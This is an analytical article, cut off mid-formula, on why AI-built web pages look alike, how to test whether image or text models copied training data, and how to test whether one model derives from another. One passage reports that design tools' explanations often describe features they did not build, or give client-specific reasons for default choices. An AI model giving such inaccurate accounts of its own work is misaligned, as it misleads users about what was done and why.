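In 2025 the look people most often associated with AI-made pages was a purple gradient on white. Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, a set of instructions its Claude models can load before building a page, listed such gradients among "generic AI-generated aesthetics", along with overused fonts such as Inter and Roboto. The look was not new, and models probably picked it up from pages that people had made. A May 2026 post by CodePen, a site for sharing web code, associated purple gradient text with the era of "crypto and early AI".

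Claude later became known for a different look. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide to one of the company's earlier models, describes a "consistent default house style" of cream backgrounds, serif headlines, italic accent words and terracotta or amber highlights. According to the guide, the style suits restaurants, hotels and portfolios but is a poor fit for health care, finance and dashboards. A dentist's page in cream and terracotta therefore probably reflects the model's default, unless the client asked for those colours.

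Anthropic also warns in the guide that generic instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to move the model to another fixed palette instead of making its pages more varied. It therefore recommends specifying a palette or having the model propose several directions first. We would expect this shift to another palette if the remaining options are also very unequal. Suppose a model uses cream for 90% of pages, pale blue for 8% and everything else for 2%. If a ban on cream only removes that option, pale blue rises to 80%. In Parikh's one-word answers, broccoli similarly made up most of the vegetables other than carrots.

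Even so, the same guide includes a ready-made instruction that begins with "NEVER" and forbids purple gradients and the usual fonts. The later version of the *Frontend Design* instructions on skills.sh relies more on positive guidance, directing the model to base its visual choices on the client's industry, materials and vocabulary. It also identifies another default to avoid unless it is the best option: a big number with a small label, supporting statistics and a gradient accent.

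Instructions against the purple look may have helped create the cream one. CodePen's author suspected this because the cream look seemed to spread around the time Anthropic published its design instructions. But the timing is only suggestive, and Anthropic's guide describes the cream style as a default of the model. Testing the idea would require building the same pages with and without the instructions.

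Most of the evidence on how common the look is comes from observers. CodePen's author recognised it on the websites of two restaurants in Bend, Oregon, and judged it more widespread than the looks of Bootstrap or Tailwind UI, two popular sets of ready-made page components. But the author identified Claude from the appearance alone, so these sites can't confirm that Claude produces the look.

People also use these design elements. Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic* quotes the New Yorker writer Kyle Chayka's description of cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents and italic serifs. Its author is then dismayed to notice an off-white background and rusty orange accents on their own site. Serif type also has its own appeal. In *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts*, a designer recalls an AI startup that favoured serifs partly so that people would not be afraid of it.

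Some designers have changed their own sites to avoid looking AI-made. Naz Hamid returned to blue, and Simson reports in *The vibes are off* that Ethan Marcotte also cited Chayka's article when describing a redesign. If enough people abandon the style, it will identify AI-made pages more reliably than it did at first.

### Seventy-three businesses, mostly on one platform

A default matters more when many people use the same tool. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students built for different real businesses, including a taco truck, a veterinary clinic and a Saudi industrial contractor. The course strongly recommended Lovable, a platform that builds websites from plain-language requests, but allowed other tools. Students received credit for original designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

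The researchers used DINOv3, an image embedding model, to compare screenshots of the full home pages. The average similarity was 0.23, but the median site had a similarity of 0.49 with its closest neighbour. The two most similar pages, at 0.86, belonged to IT consultancies, and both had dark headline areas, gradient accents and the same rhythm of sections.

One clustering grouped 64 of the 73 sites into six recurring styles. The largest, a headline area above a grid of uniform cards, included 21 sites, among them two IT firms, a barber and a credit card app. Sixteen of these sites used this layout with dark colours and five with light. The number of styles is uncertain, since other reasonable clustering settings gave from 3 to 12. Knowing the type of business removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about which of the six styles a site had.

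Boussioux and colleagues also report that the students' businesses had an effective number of 21.6 types, while their websites had an effective number of 12.0 designs. They conclude that the designs were far less varied than the businesses. This comparison is misleading, because the two numbers use different scales. The version of the Vendi score used for the designs is

effective number = 1 / (average squared similarity over all pairs)

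where the average includes each page paired with itself. For the businesses, two of the same type count as having a similarity of 1 and two of different types a similarity of 0. An effective number of 21.6 then means an average of 1/21.6, or 0.046. But a bakery and a coffee shop have something in common, just as two different web pages do. If businesses of different types had a similarity of 0.2, the average would be 0.046 + 0.954 × 0.04, or about 0.084, and the effective number would fall to about 11.8. The whole drop from 21.6 to 12.0 could therefore come from the change of scale.

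The fonts are more concrete evidence. Playfair Display was the headline font on 24 sites and Cormorant Garamond on 12, and half the sites used Inter for body text. Nothing about a taco truck or a clinic requires these fonts. Colours were also concentrated. Of the 54 sites with a vivid accent colour, 28 used a warm or earthy one and 11 used blue, although photographs affected these counts.

The study still has no outside baseline. The students attended the same lectures, saw the same examples and followed the same grading rules, and some pasted text from the assignment into their prompts, all of which could have made their sites more alike. Small-business websites made with templates might be just as similar. Boussioux and colleagues plan to compare the sites with template-based and professionally designed ones, and to check their similarity scores against human judgement. Until then, the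 study is good evidence that these sites shared a few styles, but not that AI made them more alike than other methods would have.

When the researchers used only the first screen of each page, the effective number of designs rose from 12.0 to 24.2. Scores from differently cropped images are not strictly comparable, but the average similarity and the similarity of closest neighbours also indicated more variety. Much of the likeness seems to lie further down the page, so it is worth scrolling before judging by eye that two sites are different.

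### How defaults survive the design process

The students wanted to be original, and 48 of the 78 who wrote usable reflections discussed distinctiveness or the generic look of AI designs. But how much students felt they had led the work barely correlated with how unusual their sites were (0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.32). Boussioux and colleagues point out that students saw their own site but not the distribution of everyone else's, so they could not tell whether theirs was unusual.

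Nine recordings of students at work suggest how the default styles stayed in the students' pages. Only 15 of 440 spoken judgements were about originality, while most were about whether something worked or looked good. In the few cases where the researchers could compare speech with prompts, students included 27 of the 38 wishes they had spoken aloud in their prompts. Later prompts mostly asked for bug fixes or general adjustments such as "more professional". The exact counts are provisional because an AI model first coded the recordings and human checks were unfinished.

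Feedback from site owners and customers didn't correct the problem. In 65 accounts of showing them a site, they wanted accurate opening hours, working links and easier navigation, but nobody asked for the site to look less like other websites.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify the same weak points in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*. They reviewed 63 articles and posts about building websites by prompt and tried six tools. They argue that defaults enter mainly when a user writes the first prompt and when they decide what to change afterwards. A user who lacks technical confidence may accept the first plausible page because changing it seems difficult. The paper analyses risks rather than measuring them, but its analysis fits what the students did.

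Shin and colleagues also note that people's websites were becoming more alike before generative AI, because many used the same frameworks. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that differences in layout between websites fell by more than 30% after 2007. Models trained on those websites would learn the common patterns even if training itself removed no variety.

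### Stated reasons and finished pages

Design tools often produce a rationale along with a design, which can make a default look like a decision about a particular client. In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, models produced a sparse, minimalist page for a Japanese retail chain, with a rationale that cited Japanese cultural preference, although Japanese websites are often dense with information.

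Imteyaz and colleagues tested whether such explanations match the finished designs. They gave 24 tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt, which produced 120 interfaces. They extracted every claim in the explanations that was specific enough to check, such as a three-column grid. Two evaluators gave each claim 1 point if the tool had fully built it, half a point if partly and 0 if not. The average was 0.75 overall and 0.66 for tasks about interactive behaviour. Claude scored highest, at 0.87, and Firebase Studio lowest, at 0.53.

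Imteyaz and colleagues summarise this by saying that roughly a quarter of the stated reasoning was not built. Because claims could receive half points, an average of 0.75 could mean that a quarter of the claims were missing entirely, or that half were only partly built.

Even with a perfect score, the explanation may not be the real reason for a choice. A page can match the tool's plan for a warm cream background "to reassure anxious patients" and still be the model's usual page. A simple check is to request a page for an accountant. If the cream background stays and only the explanation changes, reassuring patients probably had little to do with the choice.

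The same study reports that the five tools' designs converged in appearance and layout, but the evidence for this is weaker. Between pairs of tools, the average visual distance ranged only from 0.119 to 0.151 and the average layout distance from 0.181 to 0.211, while colour distances varied more, from 20.6 to 39.7. The narrow ranges show that all the pairs were about equally far apart, but they don't show that the designs were similar. To show similarity, the researchers would need to compare these distances with those between human designs for the same tasks, or at least between designs for different tasks. The tools also had to work without outside frameworks or libraries, which may have made the designs more alike.

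### A look shared by all models and a look spread by one

A style can become common on the web because most models favour it, or because many people use one model that favours it. The results from *Design Creativity Bench* help to distinguish these cases for layouts:

| Model | Distinctiveness from other companies' models, same brief | Distinctiveness between its own designs, different product field |
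|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.558 | 0.589 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.592 | 0.581 |

GPT-6 Astra has a house style, since its designs for two different products were more alike than its design and a rival's for the same product. Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern, so more of its sameness is shared with other models. Claude Fable 5.1 was also fairly close to its rivals, even though people say they can recognise Claude's pages at a glance. Both can be true, because a page can combine a layout that most models use with colours and fonts that mainly one model uses, and the score gives little weight to colour and was trained to ignore many changes in styling.

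How much a house style matters depends on how many people use the model. If a model makes a share s of all AI-designed pages, the expected distinctiveness between one user's page and a random AI-made page is

s · (distinctiveness within the model) + (1 − s) · (distinctiveness from other models)

For GPT-6 Astra, this is about 0.63 if the model makes 10% of all pages, 0.56 if it makes half of them, and 0.47 if it makes all of them. For Kimi K3, it rises from 0.55 to 0.58 to 0.62 at the same shares. So GPT-6 Astra is a better choice than Kimi K3 for standing out when few others use it, but a worse one when most do. These figures assume that the pages have similar purposes, as the paired briefs did.

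Rusia and colleagues used the same reasoning to weight their overall ranking. From traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, they estimated a 10% chance that two AI-made designs come from the same model. GPT-6 Astra ranks first overall at 10%, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overtake it at 25%. The true chance is unknown because OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use a company's own tools. It could be far higher than 10% in a class where nearly everyone uses one platform.

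Shared instructions can also spread a style. The plugin version of Anthropic's *Frontend Design* has more than 1.1 million installs, although some of those users may be inactive. Two people with different prompts may therefore send the model the same long design instructions without thinking of them as part of their request. A platform can also add its own templates and components, and the study of student websites could not separate their effects from the model's own tendencies.

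Qiu and colleagues found that stock openings and closings in text emerged during instruction tuning, and that preference training then changed them selectively. A model's usual page style could have the same origin, but the study looked only at text.

The most direct way to test a particular page is to change one thing at a time. Someone with a dentist's page could give the same brief to models from several companies, then ask the original model to design pages for a bakery and a law firm, and finally repeat the original brief without the platform or plugin.

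| Where the feature appears | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| On dental pages from most models, but not on pages for other businesses | The brief, or a convention for dental websites |
| On pages from most models, whatever the business | A default that the models share |
| On one model's pages for every business, but rarely on other models' pages | That model's house style |
| Only when the platform or plugin is in use | The platform's templates or the added instructions |

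Each combination needs several runs. A model that uses a cream background half the time has a 12.5% chance of using it on all three businesses' pages, which could make an occasional choice look like a fixed one.

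## Testing whether an output was copied from training data

Two image models may produce nearly the same picture because both copied the same training picture. Researchers have trained pairs of models on separate sets of pictures to test whether their outputs can be this similar without any shared training pictures.

### Two models without a training picture in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) split CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into two non-overlapping sets. They trained one diffusion model on each set, then had both models generate images from the same random noise. They repeated this with sets ranging from a single face to 100,000.

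With up to 100 faces per training set, each model reproduced a face from its own set, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000 faces, the outputs still resembled particular training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the pictures in their training sets. The two sets had no pictures in common, so copying can't explain this agreement.

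Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models of different designs in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, which also first appeared in 2023. They trained all the models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They then started pairs of models from the same 10,000 samples of noise and used SSCD, an embedding model built to recognise altered copies of an image, to compare the resulting pictures. Even for the two least similar of the seven models, 70% of the picture pairs had a similarity above 0.6.

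Because these models shared their training data, their agreement could have come from copying. The researchers therefore varied the size of the training set and checked how many outputs matched a training picture. With very few pictures, the models agreed because they reproduced the same ones. With many pictures, they agreed on new ones. Together, the two studies give four cases:

| Training pictures | Models trained on the same set | Models trained on separate sets |
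|---|---|---|
| Few | Outputs alike, and copied | Outputs different, but copied |
| Many | Outputs alike, and mostly new | Outputs alike, and new |

Similarity between two models' outputs is a poor test for copying, because models can produce similar outputs without copying training data and different outputs even when both copy from it.

Later studies repeated the experiment with separate sets. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, used two sets of 30,000 faces and two network designs. The outputs of models trained on different sets were closer to each other than to the nearest training pictures. A simple formula reproduced much of the agreement:

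x₀ = μ + Σ^(1/2) (Σ + σ²I)^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the starting noise, σ is its strength, x₀ is the finished picture, μ is the average training picture, and Σ describes how the pixels vary together. No individual training picture appears in the formula, so any two sets with the same μ and Σ give the same result. When the researchers split the pictures so that these statistics differed, the trained models produced much less similar pictures.

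The agreement is also weaker in the details. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the original experiment and got similar results with two other training objectives. They then gave the same photographs, with slight noise added, to two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. At the lowest noise level, the directions in which the two models changed the pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.55. A match in fine detail is therefore probably better evidence of copying than a match in composition.

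### Why diffusion models don't always copy

It is surprising that these models produce anything new. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the clean picture behind a noisy one. If it did this perfectly for its training set, its estimate would be a weighted average of the training pictures, with weights proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the noisy picture and a training picture. Suppose two training pictures are at distances of 10 and 11. When σ is 10, the nearer one gets about 1.1 times the weight of the other. When σ is 1, it gets about 36,000 times the weight. As the noise disappears, the average therefore turns into a single training picture, and a model that learned its training task perfectly would only ever copy.

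*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) attributes the difference to how much of the noisy picture each pixel can use. In its mathematical model, each pixel depends only on a small patch around it, which may fit many training pictures. The model copies when the patch carries more information about the training picture than the logarithm of the number of pictures. For 100,000 pictures, that limit is about 16.6 bits. A patch with 10 bits would leave about 100 possible pictures, so no single picture would dominate the average. This simplified model closely predicted the individual outputs of real networks early in training, with a median r² of roughly 0.9, but the match declined later.

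Copying also depends on training time. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 faces. The networks needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good pictures, whatever the size of the set. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per training picture. At that rate, a network trained on 1,000 pictures would start copying after about 300,000 steps. Larger networks started copying sooner.

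*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found the same proportional relationship in much larger networks. It also compared two models throughout training, each trained on a separate set of only 2,048 faces. At first the two produced nearly identical faces. Once copying began, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces became more like those in its own training set. The number of pictures needed for two models to produce matching outputs therefore depends on how long training lasts.

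Majhi and Bagchi (2026) counted copies most directly, in *The Null Is the Hard Part*. They trained small diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps and generated 500 pictures with each. They counted an output as a copy if its distance from a training picture was less than a quarter of the typical spacing between pictures.

| Training pictures | Copies among 500 outputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
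| 200 | 401 and 394 in two runs |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 and 6 in two runs |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0, checked against 2,000 of the training pictures |

Training a model on 1,000 pictures for three times as long raised the count to 24, which fits the findings on training time.

Commercial systems don't meet the conditions of these experiments. Users normally can't start two companies' models from the same noise, and the companies collect different pictures. Most of the experiments also used small images of a single kind, such as faces, which leaves less room for outputs to differ. The experiments show that near-identical pictures can arise without copying, but not how often this happens between commercial systems. A large training set doesn't rule out copying either, because it can contain thousands of copies of the same picture.

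### Checking a single picture

Suppose a generated picture of a dentist's waiting room looks like a stock photograph. If the training data are available, the first step is to use a copy-detection embedding such as SSCD to search them for the closest picture. Ordinary image embeddings capture subject matter, so almost any two waiting rooms would score as similar.

No single similarity score separates copies from other pictures. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 for CIFAR-10 but noted that pictures scoring above 0.4 already look very similar. Pictures that share a template can also score high without being copies. *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, reports a similarity of 0.92 between two bar charts with the same design but completely different data. The same problem could affect screenshots of two web pages built from one template.

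It helps to compare the closest match with the next closest. Favero and colleagues and Bonnaire and colleagues used the rule

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training pictures. If these are 2 and 10, the ratio is 0.2 and the output counts as a copy. If they are 2 and 2.5, the output is about equally close to two pictures and the rule doesn't flag it. In one example in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), the five retrieved pictures had SSCD scores of 0.386, 0.352, 0.342, 0.247 and 0.239, so none of them stood out.

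If the training data contain the same picture twice, both distances are small, the ratio is close to 1, and the rule misses a perfect copy. This is a serious weakness, because earlier work found that memorised pictures often have many near-duplicates in the training data. It is therefore best to group the duplicates first and compare the output with the nearest picture outside the group. The size of the group is also useful evidence of copying, but not proof. Majhi and Bagchi took their control pictures from among the most duplicated captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images, and the model they tested had not memorised them.

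The next step is to run the prompt again with several other seeds, because a model may copy only occasionally and a small sample can easily miss it. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) classifies a prompt as memorised if at least one of 20 generated pictures has an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the training picture paired with that prompt.

Repeated output alone doesn't prove copying, because strong guidance can also make a model draw almost the same new picture from every seed. Showing that the picture was copied requires finding a match for it in the training data.

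### Varying the prompt

Changing the prompt helps to separate what the user requested from what the model added. Blue chairs beside a white desk are weak evidence of copying if the prompt asks for them, but the model must have added a particular crooked poster on the wall if no version of the prompt mentions it.

Wang and Haverals, in *Prompt-Character Divergence*, turned this idea into a score for well-known characters:

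score = cos(image, character's name) − cos(image, prompt)

A higher score means that the image is closer to the character relative to how well it fits the prompt. Even without naming Mario, a request for a video-game plumber in overalls may produce something very like him. In a test with the image generator DeepFloyd IF, the researchers divided 200 images by this score and by how closely the prompt pointed to the character. Among images from prompts that pointed to the character less closely, people saw the character in 77% of those with high scores and 19% of those with low scores.

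The score can't show that the model copied a particular picture, because a model can learn what Mario looks like from thousands of pictures. The score also sometimes reflects a general type, such as a superhero's pose. The model's tendency to draw Mario is better described as a default than as copying, unless the output also matches the details of one source.

Meaningless changes to the prompt also help test for copying. Majhi and Bagchi inserted four random tokens into prompts known to trigger memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their test detected copying for 36 pictures before the change and 11 after it. A resemblance that depends on the exact wording suggests that the model has linked that wording to a stored picture. A general default for waiting rooms should still appear after a few random tokens are added. But the test still detected copying for 11 pictures, so a resemblance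 that persists doesn't rule it out.

### Finding the right controls

A high similarity score is meaningful only when compared with the score an uncopied picture would get. Majhi and Bagchi evaluated a test based on whether a generated picture is closer to the training picture paired with its caption than to random training pictures. The test wrongly reported copying for 596 of 2,365 controls that the model had not memorised. A picture generated from a caption will usually be closer to the training picture that caption describes than to a random one, even if it was not copied.

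Their corrected test compares like with like. For each suspected picture, they generated images from its trigger prompts and took the median similarity to the original, s. They did the same for 300 other captions whose pictures the model had not memorised. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls with a similarity of at least s) / (1 + number of controls)

With 300 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, or about 0.003. Because the researchers tested many pictures, they adjusted the results so that, on average, at most 5% of the pictures they reported would be false alarms.

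The test found copying for 36 of 61 pictures from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that trigger memorised images. It used the median similarity, which reflects typical outputs and so misses pictures that the model reproduces only occasionally. When the test used the highest similarity among 12 attempts instead, it found copying for about 46. The controls also had 12 attempts, because more attempts give even an uncopied picture more chances of a high score.

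Most of this copying was inexact. Of 1,826 images generated from the trigger prompts, only 39 matched a training picture at the pixel level, and those 39 matched five training pictures in total. A search for identical pixels would have missed the rest of the detected copying, which mainly involved layout.

Developers can also test a whole model by comparing its outputs with training pictures and with similar pictures randomly held out of training. They then shuffle the labels "training" and "held out" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Majhi and Bagchi tried this on 24 generators that copied essentially nothing. A test of whether outputs were usually nearer to training pictures than to held-out ones still flagged seven of them, which had been influenced by their particular training pictures without reproducing them. A test that counted only near-copies flagged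 none of the 24, and it detected all four generators that did copy.

### How often image generators copy

The best-known early studies date from 2022 and 2023. In one, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures from 9,000 training captions, and their detection system found 170 copies, or 1.9%, as summarized in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025). The captions came from the part of the data that developers had used in the final rounds of training, where a typical picture appeared about 11 times.

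Nicholas Carlini and colleagues chose 350,000 captions of heavily duplicated pictures and generated 500 images from each. Among these 175 million images, they found copies of 109 training pictures. In a separate experiment, they trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million pictures without prompts. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), these contained copies of 1,280 training pictures, about 2.6% of the collection.

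The researchers chose captions or models that made copying easier to find, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users receive copies. The figures also can't be compared directly, because the researchers defined a copy in different ways and reported either a rate per prompt, a rate per image or a share of the training set.

Yarkoni and colleagues tested prompts closer to those people ordinarily use. They suspected that models had learned to copy from online shops, which often place many different designs on the same template photograph of a shirt, rug or phone case. These pictures differ only in the design, so software that removes exact duplicates may leave them in the training data. The researchers collected 108 short product phrases and combined them with simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 of the phrases produced at least one recognisable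 template, with 67 templates in all. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person.

They then looked for the same phrases in prompts people had written and found them in about 0.18% of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 0.05% of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts. They selected 35 short prompts from these and ran them through their procedure, and 15 produced a copied template. That share is high because they had selected prompts with phrases they already suspected, so it doesn't apply to prompts in general.

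Newer models also copied, but less than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did. Phrases that worked on that model produced some recognisable templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, often with altered details. Yarkoni and colleagues give examples for these models but no rate. Because the phrases were chosen for their effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the newer models may have templates of their own that this test would miss.

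Some outputs also combined sources. In one, a tattoo came from one photograph and the hair from another. A search that compares whole pictures could miss both photographs, so it makes sense to search for distinctive parts separately.

Two models that copy training pictures may well copy the same ones. Majhi and Bagchi trained two models on the same 200 pictures with different random seeds. One reproduced 128 of them and the other 130. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 83 pictures (128 × 130 / 200), but the overlap was 109. Some pictures seem easier to memorise than others, which would make shared copies more common in models trained on the same popular web images.

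### Copied text

A standard test is to give a language model the opening of a training text and check whether it continues the text word for word. The prompt must not contain the passage being tested, since a model can repeat text from its prompt without having memorised it. The test finds only the memorised text that these openings trigger, so it gives a minimum for how much the model has memorised.

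The timing of memorisation looks similar for at least one kind of text model. Favero and colleagues trained a text diffusion model, which fills in masked characters instead of writing from left to right. They used between 64 and 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, and the training time before the model began to produce exact or near-exact copies grew in proportion to the number of passages. These collections were tiny, so we can't use the result to estimate how often commercial chatbots copy their training data.

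The length and predictability of a match matter most in judging whether it was copied. Suppose a model that was not trained on the source had a 50% chance of producing each next token of a passage. It would produce a given five-token phrase about once in 32 attempts, but a given 50-token passage only about once in 10¹⁵. A whole paragraph with the same unusual comparisons would therefore be much harder to explain by style than the short advertising phrase that two models both used to describe phone cases.

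A long passage that appears in thousands of documents is poor evidence about a specific source. A model may well have memorised a standard privacy notice or a famous speech, but we can't tell from the match which copy it learned from.

As a control, a tester can give the model the openings of similar texts published after its training ended and measure how many consecutive words it reproduces exactly. If it reproduces 30 words of a suspected source but rarely more than six words of the newer texts, style is unlikely to explain the longer match. The newer texts should be similar to the suspected source in genre and predictability, because otherwise the difference may come from the texts rather than from training.

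### When the training data are secret

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for the source elsewhere. Yarkoni and colleagues generated 25 to 50 pictures for each prompt and searched them for repeated parts. They used software to mask the area that the design would change, such as the front of a shirt, and compared the rest. They then looked for the original with reverse image search and by browsing the shops where the product phrases came from.

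The same approach works for other outputs. For a web page, one can search for an unusual sentence in quotation marks, an odd section name, or a fragment of code. A matching page that went online after the model's release can't have been in its original training data, and may contain the model's output. An archived copy from before the training cutoff shows that copying was possible, although it doesn't prove that the company collected the page.

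A failed search is weak evidence against copying, because the source may have disappeared or be behind a login. A search of millions of pages is also likely to find something similar by chance, so a match is stronger evidence of copying when the shared details are unusual.

### Weighing the shared details

The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a shared feature favours copying:

likelihood ratio = P(feature matches if copied) / P(feature matches if not copied)

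Suppose a generated dental page and an older page share a pale background, a row of three cards and a smiling patient. Each feature appears in 80% of the model's dental pages, independently of the others. If a copy would always keep all three, the probability of this match is 1 with copying and 0.8³, or 0.512, without it. The ratio is 1 / 0.512, so the match is only about twice as likely with copying as without it.

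Suppose the pages share one strange error, such as a testimonial that thanks the dentist for "my new tooths and nail". If the model would write this error by chance on one page in 10,000, the ratio is 10,000. As evidence of copying, the error is then about 5,000 times as strong as the three common features together.

The probability of copying depends on both the ratio and how likely copying seemed beforehand. If one page in 1,000 is copied from this source, the odds start at 1 to 999. The three common features raise the probability from 0.1% to about 0.2%, while the error raises it to about 91%.

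These numbers depend on a few assumptions that often fail:

| Complication | Effect on the example |
|---|---|
| The three defaults always appear together | They count as one feature, and their ratio falls from 1.95 to 1.25 |
| A copy keeps the error only half the time | The ratio for the error falls from 10,000 to 5,000 |
| Someone found the match by searching a million unrelated pages, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same error | About 100 pages would match by chance |
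| Many older pages contain the same error | The error suggests copying, but not from this particular page |

Testers should estimate the probability of a match without copying from the model's other answers to the same prompt. A testimonial from "Sarah M." may be rare on real dental websites but common on pages this model writes. If testers based the estimate on real websites, a name the model uses by default would look like proof of copying.

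Even when an output shares a very rare detail with a page, the model may have learned it from that page, from a later copy, or from another model's output.

Copyright law also distinguishes likeness from copying. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court said that infringement requires copying, and that if two poets who don't know of each other write identical poems, both poems are original. It is harder to claim that a model trained on much of the web had never seen the text its output matches.

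## Testing whether one model was copied from another

Two chatbots can share a peculiar phrase even if neither has copied an older text. One company may have trained its chatbot on the other chatbot's answers, or both companies may have started from the same open model. Several tests can detect such links, but each detects only some kinds.

### Four routes between two models

The most direct way to copy a model is to use it as a base. A developer takes its published weights, the numbers it learned in training, and trains them further, which is called fine-tuning. The new model still behaves like the original in many ways. In distillation, the developer instead trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. The student may have a different design, so its weights need not resemble the teacher's.

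Habits can also spread between companies that never use each other's models. Developers may collect chatbot text from the web without meaning to. Two companies may also buy or make synthetic training data with the same third model. The four routes should leave different traces:

| Route | Expected trace | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Matching weights, and similar answers even on subjects that later training didn't cover | Separate training on nearly the same text |
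| Distillation | A shift towards one teacher since the student's earlier version, without matching weights | Data from a relative of that teacher |
| Chatbot text from the web | A loose likeness to the most widely used chatbots, stronger in models with newer data | Habits learned from human writing |
| Data from the same third model | Two models that each resemble the third more than they resemble each other | Distillation between the two |

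Parikh found a possible example of the last route in Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model. When asked to pick a word, the base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after instruction tuning it did so in 27 of 198. The tuning examples include a simulated tool that returns random words, and the word it returned most often was "serendipity". This is only a correlation, and the word is rare in the tuning data as a whole. But if the examples did cause the habit, another company's model could develop it by training on the same data, without the company using Olmo.

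### Comparing weights and training records

Someone with the weights of both models can fairly easily detect a shared base. Reordering a network's hidden units, its internal computing elements, doesn't change the output as long as their connections move with them. Similar units in two separately trained models would therefore be in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's order.

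*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was copied from another. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With only ten units, a perfect match would happen by chance about once in 3.6 million cases, and real models have thousands of units. The paper applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. Of these pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after it was copied from its parent.

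Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that realigns the units first. This test also separated related from unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if its weights started from different random values, so a negative result on either test doesn't rule out distillation.

If a suspected copy's weights are secret, the owner of the original model can test for copying with a record of the order of its training texts. Language models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to texts they saw late in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, checked whether a suspected copy's probabilities for the owner's training texts rise with their position in that order. If the owner shuffled the texts at random,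 an independent model can show this pattern only by chance, even if it learned from the same texts, so the owner can set the test's false-alarm rate exactly.

When applied to more than 40 fine-tuned models, the test gave a p-value of around one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. It can also work without access to the suspect model's probabilities, by estimating them from repeated answers. Its main drawback is that it requires the training order, which normally only the owner has and many companies would be reluctant to disclose.

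### Comparing answers

Outsiders can usually see only a model's outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of models thousands of short random prompts and counted how often both produced the same next token. No fixed rate of agreement proves that one model was derived from the other, so they also measured how often the suspected copy agreed with control models it was not derived from. The test identifies a model as the source only if it agrees with the suspected copy more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain.

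On two collections of open models, the test found 80 to 90% of the real links, and 90 to 95% of the links it reported were real. Adding prompts helped it find more real links but also produced more false ones, because it began to detect weaker similarities that had other causes. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of reported links that were real fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included specialised models for fields such as medicine and programming.

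Even good controls can mislead if they don't include a model trained on similar data. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the same measure to Pythia 1.4B, an open research model. The model agreed with two of its own fine-tuned versions on 82% and 77% of prompts. It agreed on 80% with a model trained separately on nearly the same text, more than with one of its own fine-tuned versions. Agreement with ten other unrelated models ranged from 49 to 65%.

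A cheaper method uses the one-word answers that make collapse so visible. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models ten simple requests, such as naming a random number or colour, in four languages, usually 30 times each. The distribution of a model's answers serves as its fingerprint. The distance between two fingerprints is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the 40 prompts:

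JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

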